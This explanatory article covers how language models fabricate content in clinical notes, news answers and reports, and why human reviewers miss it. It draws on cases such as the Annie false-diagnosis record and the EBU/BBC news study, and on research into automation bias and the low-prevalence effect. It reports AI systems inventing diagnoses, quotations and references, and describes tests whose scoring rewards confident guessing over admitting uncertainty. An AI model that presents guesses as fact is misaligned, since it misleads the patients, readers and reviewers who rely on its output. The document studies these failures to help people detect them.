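# Overreliance on AI-generated content and missed fabrications in medicine, journalism and transport

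## What counts as a fabrication, a reviewer and overreliance

Language models are computer programs that write text, and doctors, journalists and engineers use them to draft notes, articles and reports. Some of what the programs write is false but looks right, such as a symptom nobody reported, an invented quotation or a regulation that does not exist. Organisations usually ask a person to check the drafts before anyone acts on them, but that person often misses the errors.

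A healthy Londoner in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he had never had diabetes. An AI tool called Annie, which summarises incoming documents for doctors' surgeries, had added type 2 diabetes and probable angina to his record around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis. According to a National Health Service (NHS) representative cited in Nolan's *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (2025), a member of staff had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version.

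### Fabrications and other errors

A fabrication is content that an AI system produces with no basis in its source or in fact, but presents as if it had one. Researchers mostly call this "hallucination", though they have used the word in different ways. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers who studied automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Later writers extended it to almost any fluent statement that is factually wrong.

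Liu and colleagues propose a clearer definition, under which an output contains a hallucination when at least one of its claims is false relative to a stated reference, given a rule for which source takes priority when two conflict. Suppose a model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is wrong if the reference is the passage but correct if it is the real world.

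The example is simplified, but the point matters in practice because nobody can check a draft without first settling what to check it against. A clinical note has to be checked against what happened in the consultation, a quotation against what the speaker said, and a bridge report against the condition of the bridge and the rules in force. A blood pressure reading that nobody took is therefore a fabrication even if the number is about right, since a later reader will assume it was measured.

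Some fabrications contradict the source and others add to it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) illustrates both with a news article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the article, while one mentioning a Chinese trial of a Covid vaccine adds something that isn't in it. Additions are arguably harder to check, because the reviewer has to read the whole source to establish that something isn't there.

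An outdated fact is a different kind of error. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, when the right answer is Paris. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give this example in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, and don't count the answer as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data. Cossio does count errors about time, but the example given, that the novelist Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016, was never true and looks like a plain fabrication. The narrower usage of Bang and colleagues serves a reviewer better, because someone who looks up an outdated regulation finds a real document and, with luck, its replacement, while someone who looks up a fabricated one finds nothing.

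Omissions are also distinct from fabrications, but leaving something out can create a false claim. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several errors by ambient scribes, the software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. One summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, which is purely an omission. In another case, the test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped the word "null", leaving the patient with a diagnosis that had no basis in the test.

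The Next Web's article treats all of these as transcription errors and holds that no hallucinated fact misled anyone. This seems inconsistent with one of its own cases, in which a note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac. The doctor had neither prescribed the drug nor discussed it. It is unclear whether the software misheard something or invented the advice, but either way, nothing in the consultation matches what the note recorded.

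Finally, a fabrication does not require intent to deceive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates the risks of malicious use of AI, such as scams, from those of malfunctions, though both can produce the same words. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fake interview to fool readers is lying, whereas a reporter who asks for a summary of a real interview and prints, in good faith, a sentence the speaker never said has missed a fabrication.

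### Why the draft looks finished

Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting the model until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To write a draft, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Cossio notes that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of this procedure. The draft is accurate to the extent that true continuations are also likely ones.

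The procedure produces complete sentences in the expected format whether or not the details have a basis. Annie's summary gave doses and directions for the drugs the patient was supposedly taking. It also placed the hospital at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", with a matching postcode. Every field of the form was filled in. A tired colleague would more likely have left a gap or a question mark where information was missing, which would have shown a reviewer what to check.

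Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that errors are difficult to detect because true and fabricated statements are written in the same fluent and often confident language. People conflate polish with reliability. This is reasonable with human authors, who usually need some knowledge of a subject to write a polished and specific document about it, but a language model can produce the same polish without that knowledge. Sarah Preum of Dartmouth, whose team analysed more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care practices, says in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." The drafts her team examined often missed clinical context.

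### From source to later discovery

There are several stages between the original evidence and the harm, and who or what fills each one depends on the organisation. The reviewer is the person whose job is to check AI output before it takes effect. The table gives typical examples for each stage.

| Stage | Clinic | Newsroom | Transport organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Consultation, hospital letter, test result | Interview, court file, press release | Inspection data, site photographs, regulations |
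| Model | Ambient scribe or summarising tool | Chatbot or transcription tool | Chatbot or report-writing assistant |
| Draft | Clinical note, summary, reply to a patient | Article, quotation, headline | Inspection report, safety document, public notice |
| Reviewer | Doctor, nurse or records clerk | Reporter, then editor | Engineer or the manager who signs |
| Use | Treatment, prescription, referral | Publication | Filing, repair, a decision to close or reopen a line |
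| Later discovery | Patient or another clinician | Reader or the person misquoted | Regulator, auditor or member of the public |

In the London case, the source was a document the surgery had received, and the reviewer was a medical summariser, a member of staff who condenses such documents for the record. Use began when the summariser saved the file. The saved file presumably led to the eye screening invitation, though Nolan could not establish this for certain. The false diagnosis was discovered at a routine blood test, when a nurse questioned it and the patient confirmed he was not diabetic.

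The nurse's question was an independent check, meaning a check against evidence that did not come from the AI output, in this case the patient in front of him. A colleague who only reread Annie's summary to see if it made sense would have had little reason to doubt it beyond the strange address, because the diabetes, angina and listed drugs were medically consistent with each other.

The summariser's part in this case is hard to classify. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects, but here a reviewer noticed the fault without correcting it. Because the false record went into use, the case counts as a missed fabrication, meaning one that passes review and that someone then sends, publishes, files or acts on. A reviewer has to notice the fault and also make sure that the corrected version is saved, despite interruptions or difficulties with the software.

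Ambient scribes make the first stage of the chain unusually fragile because their source is a spoken conversation. A doctor who signs the note later, without a recording, can check it only against memory. Patients also remember the conversation, and sometimes they catch what the professional missed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch, the patient watchdog for England, includes several accounts of patients who noticed errors that a health professional had not. One of them, who worked in healthcare, found a misdiagnosis in a summary. These accounts come from 44 people who chose to write in, so they show that such errors reach patients but not how often. In a separate, representative poll of 4,039 adults, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content.

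Some systems, such as AI agents, act on their own output without a reviewer. Bengio and colleagues contrast these agents, which can cause harm before anyone has a chance to intervene, with AI that produces text for people to review.

### Overreliance and related terms

Overreliance means accepting AI output more often, or with less checking, than its accuracy warrants. A driver overrelies on a satellite navigation device by following its directions without question through a town whose streets have changed since the device's map was made. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output that would have helped. The same driver underrelies on the device by ignoring its accurate warning about a traffic jam because it gave them a wrong turn last week.

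Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. Trust is a feeling, and either can occur without the other. A doctor may distrust an ambient scribe and still sign its notes unread because the waiting room is full. Asking reviewers how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do when it makes mistakes.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for evidence. A driver, for example, stops reading road signs because the navigation screen shows the way. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the clinical version, in which a clinician accepts the system's guidance and stops looking for evidence to confirm it. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it has usually worked. After a year of good directions, the driver no longer looks over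 the route before setting off. The two overlap, although researchers had typically treated them separately, according to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

Either one can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong automated output, such as when the driver follows the device's instruction to turn the wrong way into a one-way street. An omission error is failing to notice or act on something the system left out, such as when a lorry driver hits a low bridge that the device did not flag. Signing off a clinical note that contains the Prozac advice is a commission error, as is acting on any other missed fabrication. Failing to see that the migraine instruction is missing from the note is an omission error.

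### When reliance is justified

Most reliance on automated output does no harm, and much of it helps. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both effects in an experiment that used simple safety alerts and no language model. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine hypothetical patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of medicines contained one dangerous error. The system gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the error for three, and for the other three missed the error and raised a false alarm about a safe drug. The researchers warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, told them to always double-check, and gave them a drug reference to check against.

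Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous prescription in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and incorrect ones raised it to 77.8%. False alarms also led students to withhold the safe drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts.

If these rates stayed fixed, then by rough calculation, fewer dangerous prescriptions would slip through with a system than with no alerts once the system worked in a little over 41% of cases. The rates would probably change, since people's habits change with a system's record. Still, a tool can reduce the total number of errors even when its users miss most of its failures. An organisation that looks only at the total will be pleased with the tool, although patients whose prescribing errors the alerts miss will be worse off than with no tool.

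How much a system's output should be checked also depends on how accurate the alternative is. Healthwatch received praise for AI scribes as well as complaints. One patient said their clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones, and Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. The University of Melbourne's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* warns that the promised productivity gains will probably disappear if clinicians must meticulously verify every note, and that large amounts of unreliable data will enter the health system if they do not.

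A missed fabrication is therefore not proof of overreliance, though some definitions imply that it is. Ibrahim and colleagues give a common definition, in which a person overrelies by adopting a wrong output. This is convenient in experiments, where the researcher knows which outputs are wrong and can count how many of them people accept. But under this definition, a reviewer who checked as carefully as the system's record called for and was unlucky counts as overreliant, while one who signed everything unread does not if the drafts happened to be right.

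The rate at which people accept AI output also doesn't show whether they rely on it too much. Imagine 100 drafts, ten of which contain a fabrication. A reviewer who rejects ten drafts at random will on average catch one fabrication, miss nine and reject nine good drafts. A reviewer who rejects exactly the ten faulty drafts catches every fabrication and rejects no good drafts. Both reviewers accept 90% of the drafts, which matches the share without fabrications, but only the second can tell good drafts from faulty ones.

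## How language models produce errors that look correct

A reviewer can tell good drafts from faulty ones only if the two differ visibly. Language models learn the form of a correct answer much more reliably than its content, so many of the signs people look for in a good draft also appear in faulty ones.

### From a missing fact to a specific answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

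At each step, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability. In the many training sentences about birthdays, a date nearly always follows "her birthday is", so dates get almost all of the probability. Albert Einstein's birthday appears so often that one date gets most of it. A less famous researcher's birthday may appear once or never, and then the probability spreads thinly over many dates. The model still has to produce something, so it picks one of them.

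That thin spread is the sign that the fact is missing, but the reader sees only a single date in the requested format, which looks just like a date that the training text repeated many times. Whatever the model writes next will tend to fit that date. If the draft goes on to give the person's age, the age will most likely match the invented date, much as Annie's invented hospital address came with a matching postcode.

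### Why accurate training text would not be enough

Some errors are copies of false statements in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that errors would arise even if every training sentence were true. They compare writing a valid statement with the simpler task of classifying a given statement as valid or not. A model that can write statements can, in effect, also classify them, because it assigns a probability to every statement it could write.

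To make this precise, they count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is one divided by the number of possible erroneous statements. They then imagine testing this classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements and half errors picked at random. Their inequality links the two tasks:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous statements) − δ

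The ratio is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of true text those statements make up. Standard training pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down.

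The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the mixture. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors and the model gives one of them a probability above 1/1,000, so the classifier wrongly accepts it. That error makes up only 1/2,000 of the mixture, but the model will write it more than once in every 1,000 statements. The two subtracted terms allow for true statements that fall below the cut-off and are wrongly rejected.

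For example, suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday and the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Since 364 of the dates are wrong, the cut-off is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It is correct on the erroneous half of the mixture and wrong on the valid half, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ at zero, the generation error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

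As a rule of thumb, after this first stage of training, a model should invent answers about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, in which many items seen only once suggest that many more were not seen at all. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not allow for prompts or the answer "I don't know".

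The rule gives reviewers some idea of where to look for errors. Grammar, spelling and the stock phrases of professions such as radiology and air traffic control recur constantly in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. A dose, an inspection date or the number of a clause in a regulation may appear there only once. What a patient said this morning doesn't appear there at all, so the model can get it only from the recording or document it receives.

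Invented references don't fit the rule well. Authors and journals mention publications in many places, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models are known for making them up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the models' design may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Design also explains why DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since models process text in chunks of several letters. A later DeepSeek model that spelled the word out first got the count right.

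Researchers disagree on whether fabrication is inevitable, partly because they define it differently. Cossio relies on a proof that any computable language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Under the proof's definition, any output that differs from the one correct answer is a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and otherwise output "I don't know". Such a program would be a poor assistant, but a definition that doesn't count "I don't know" as a hallucination is more useful for reviewers, who can deal with a blank field much more easily than with an invented value.

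### Why tests reward guessing

After a model's initial training, developers train it further, partly to reduce false statements, and compare versions on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it scores 0.3 points on average, while declining to answer scores none. Guessing still scores better on average if the chance is 1%. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

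Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error is three points, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right loses 1.8 points on average.

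The scoring method can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, the totals per 100 questions are about −56 for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini.

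In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if its two responses were inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. When scoring deducted a point for each error, however, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

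The experiment shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject a safeguard that works. It is weaker evidence that these scores cause models to guess, because the researchers did not train any models under a different scoring system. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in the view that fabrication is not an inherent defect of its product. Clinics and newsrooms also use models in ways that don't much resemble an exam. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state how confident a model must be before it answers. A doctor, for example, is unlikely to tell an ambient scribe when to leave a field blank.

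### Errors that survive a read-through

Many of the clearest examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from the BBC and other EBU members checked AI assistants' answers to news questions.

Language models can invent references that look real. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title that suited his field, along with a well-known university and a year. A reviewer could catch a reference like this within a minute by searching a library catalogue, but that search would not catch a citation to a real document that has nothing to do with the claim. ChatGPT, for instance, cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle to support a statement about the pope. To catch this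 kind of error, the reviewer has to open the source and look for a passage that supports the claim.

Language models can present a paraphrase as a direct quotation while keeping the speaker, the subject and the speaker's position intact. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation". She had said "savage pay cuts" and "no mitigation". The sum was right, and someone who had followed the dispute would find nothing odd in the sentence, but comparing it with the cited article reveals the changed wording.

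Searching the web for a quotation is a less reliable check. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing US tariffs as a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada's reviewer, he had called the policy "a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. A search would therefore have seemed to confirm the misquotation, and only a recording or full transcript could show what he said.

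**Details inserted into summaries** often use words from the source. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House document it cited mentioned both tariffs and fentanyl, but the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. A reviewer who searched the document for "fentanyl" would find the word and might stop there. To catch the error, they would have to compare the whole claim with the source sentence. Ambient scribes can also transcribe speech incorrectly before they summarise it.

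A small change in the order of events can also do damage. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the crime. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who checked the answer judged the error unfair to the police and expected it to lead to a complaint.

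A language model can write in the right professional style and still get the content wrong. Perplexity described surrogacy as "prohibited by law" in Czechia, where the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Gemini described a change in UK law as making it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the ban was on selling and supplying them. Both statements sound like legal advice, but that only suggests that the training text contained plenty of it. Checking them against the law would reveal the errors. The Open Data Institute did this kind of check when it compared models' answers to more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about public services with the UK government's website.

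Wrong answers can also sound confident. When Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, its answer denied that any had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

### Measured error rates

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 questions in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full study, which also included local questions.

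The 45% includes problems other than fabrication. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included giving no source at all. Accuracy problems affected 20%, and many were outdated facts, such as naming Francis as pope after his death. The study comes closest to measuring fabrication in its result for quotations. Of 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, including quotations that were altered, misattributed or invented.

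Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, but the difference came from sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

The BBC ran an earlier round alone, with answers from December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the rounds. This probably reflects some real improvement, but the samples were only 362 and 237 answers, and the first round used paid versions of some assistants. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

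Other organisations have tested newer models. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the company Forum AI asked chatbots about elections and other news. In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from several fields.

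| Test | Date | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 30 news questions to four assistants | Any significant problem | 45% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 10 false news claims put to 11 chatbots | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | Published May 2026 | More than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots | A factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
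| Artificial Analysis | Late 2026 | Difficult factual questions | A wrong answer | About 22% for Claude Fable 5.1 |

The last figure is calculated from two published scores. The AA-Omniscience index runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46 on the index, so it must have got roughly 22% wrong and declined about 10%. The best scores have risen quickly, from only slightly above zero at the test's launch to 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon by late 2026.

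The table does not show a trend or rank the tests' subjects by difficulty. NewsGuard chose claims it knew to be false, while the EBU and BBC chose questions that audiences had asked. Results also vary widely within a test. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU and BBC found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* covers chatbots as of February 2025 and health topics that the researchers chose for being prone to misinformation.

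Even for a single model on a single test, the error rate depends on whether it is calculated over all the questions or only those the model answered. GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 21% of all SimpleQA questions, or 57% of those it answered. The first figure is useful for estimating how many wrong answers the model will give, and the second for judging whether to believe a particular answer.

None of these tests measures how often a model adds false information when summarising a document. To find out how often its summarising tool invents a diagnosis, a surgery would have to check a sample of its own summaries against the original letters.

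Averages also hide intermittent errors. From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The answers were generally right, but some chatbots answered the same question correctly on some days and wrongly on others. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. It had apparently subtracted July's arrivals from the total to 1 August, which left the arrivals of 1 August in the count. The subtraction was correct and the result was plausible, so a reader could have caught the error only by checking the official half-year figure.

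### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Many chatbots now search the web or a set of documents before they answer. The system adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. This method, called retrieval, helps most with the rare facts that models otherwise make up, because the right date or dose is in the prompt and becomes a likely continuation.

ChatEurope (2026), a news project run by European media organisations, built a chatbot that draws only on its partners' articles and links to its sources. After 16 months and nearly 89,700 messages, the team concluded that the approach works as long as the articles contain the answer. Its first model, chosen for speed, left out details from the articles, and a slower, more capable one did much better. Vague questions still made the chatbot more likely to use articles from the wrong period. The team assessed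 its own chatbot and gave no error rate.

Retrieval can also supply a bad source. Copilot's answer to a question about bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. Models can misreport reliable sources too, as Gemini did with the White House document on tariffs. A link to the source makes such errors easier to check, but it may also make the answer look as if it has already been checked.

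Web search also seems to make chatbots less likely to decline to answer. The EBU and BBC cite earlier NewsGuard research in which chatbots left 31% of questions unanswered in August 2024 but none a year later, as they adopted web search. NewsGuard saw this as one reason the chatbots were repeating more false claims.

Finally, retrieval cannot find a document that nobody has written yet. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking several chatbots about claims it was investigating, just before publishing its findings. The chatbots made multiple errors, including saying that pictures and footage came from Iran or Israel when they did not.

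## Why people check less when a system is usually right

People who use a chatbot or an ambient scribe every day mostly see correct output, and each correct draft makes checking the next one seem less worthwhile. Psychologists first measured this problem in aviation, where automatic systems had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do.

### Missed failures in flight simulators

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every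 ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so constant reliability may be enough to cause complacency, even without a good record. When participants had nothing to do except monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so the failures were not hard to see.

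That experiment compared different patterns of automation, so it did not show whether people would have noticed the same events without automation. Skitka made this comparison with 80 students in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong or miss things, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

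Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid made even more errors when it gave wrong instructions. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen throughout. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

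The aid still improved the overall result, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, much as the prescribing alerts did for the medical students. The students in this study underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Their general doubt evidently did not lead them to check it in particular cases. Those who felt more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions (the correlation was 0.66), but they answered that question after the task and may have been explaining their own behaviour in hindsight.

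In Skitka's next experiment, students working in pairs missed about as many unannounced events as students working alone. The experiment used the same simulation with 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs in which the co-pilot also did multiplication problems. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference to these omissions, and neither did explaining automation bias to them or displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

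Commission errors were easier to reduce. In a journal article on automation bias in two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that training people about the bias reduced these errors. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while an unannounced event gives them no cue. The finding is mildly encouraging for reviewers of AI drafts, since accepting a fabrication is a commission error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but this finding suggests that they can reduce part of it.

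Students doing a joystick task for course credit are very different from professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have screens instead of most dials, simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that both experts and novices are prone to complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This makes some sense, because practising with a system that works mostly gives people more experience of it working.

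### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of attention. People with several tasks cannot watch everything, so they look most often where they are likely to be needed. They check an automated task less often when it rarely surprises them, and they miss failures that happen between checks. Automation bias works similarly, because once the system has supplied an answer, people give less attention to the raw information that might contradict it.

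The account fits the 1993 experiment well, since complacency disappeared when no other task competed for attention. It fits Skitka's results less well. If students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, those with the aid should have kept the symbol on target better than those without it. Any improvement was not statistically significant, and they found the session just as difficult. Some of the attention that the aid freed seems not to have helped with either task.

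Skitka also distinguishes two ways people make commission errors. They may never look at the other information, or they may look at it and discount it because it conflicts with the system's output. A reviewer of an AI draft, for example, might never open the source document, or might open it, notice a discrepancy and trust the draft anyway. Inattention easily explains why a reviewer never opens the source, but it explains discounting the source only if the reviewer looked at it without taking in what it said.

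Some of this neglect is reasonable. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work that treats people as having limited time and thought, which leads them to accept a model's output when checking it would take more than they have. If a thorough check takes five minutes and one draft in 50 contains a fabrication, a reviewer who catches every fabrication still spends more than four hours for each one, nearly all of it on drafts that contain none. A clinic might well decide that catching a false diagnosis is worth four hours of checking, but a doctor with six notes left to sign at the end of the day will find it harder to agree.

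### Rare errors and the decision threshold

Research on airport security and radiology offers another reason why reviewers miss a good system's failures. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the experiment that started this research, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

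*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as laboratory volunteers, and that drivers become less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is unlikely to account for all of these misses.

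In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe the effect using signal detection theory, which separates two influences on the miss rate. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the decision threshold is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Past research has consistently found that when targets are rare, people mainly raise their threshold, while their sensitivity stays the same.

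A made-up example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose we can score how suspicious a reviewer finds each draft. Sound drafts average 0 and faulty ones average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. The reviewer rejects every draft that scores above the threshold. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 drafts, ten of which are faulty.

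| Threshold | Faulty drafts accepted | Sound drafts rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 of 10 | 157 of 990 | 159 |
| 2.0 | 5.0 of 10 | 23 of 990 | 28 |
| 3.3 | 9.0 of 10 | 0.5 of 990 | 9.5 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty drafts from sound ones in every row. With the threshold at 1, they catch more than eight of the ten faulty drafts but send back 157 sound ones, which colleagues will not tolerate for long. A threshold of 3.3 gives the fewest total errors, but the reviewer then accepts nine of the ten faulty drafts. Someone who accepted every draft unread would make ten errors, only slightly more than this minimum. A reviewer who aims only to make the fewest errors will therefore accept almost every draft.

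What this leaves out is that some errors are worse than others. If p is the share of faulty drafts and k is how many times worse it is to accept a faulty draft than to reject a sound one, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

best threshold = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ (p × k)] ÷ d′

With p at 1% and k at 1, the best threshold is 3.3. It falls to 1 only when k reaches 99. For an invented drug allergy, even 99 may be too low. But the reviewer has to deal with every needless rejection immediately, while a missed fabrication usually harms someone else later.

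When errors are rare, people may also stop looking sooner. Caruso and colleagues describe a model of visual search with a second threshold, which sets how long someone searches before concluding that there is nothing to find. A reviewer who expects a ten-page report to be free of errors may stop checking around page three.

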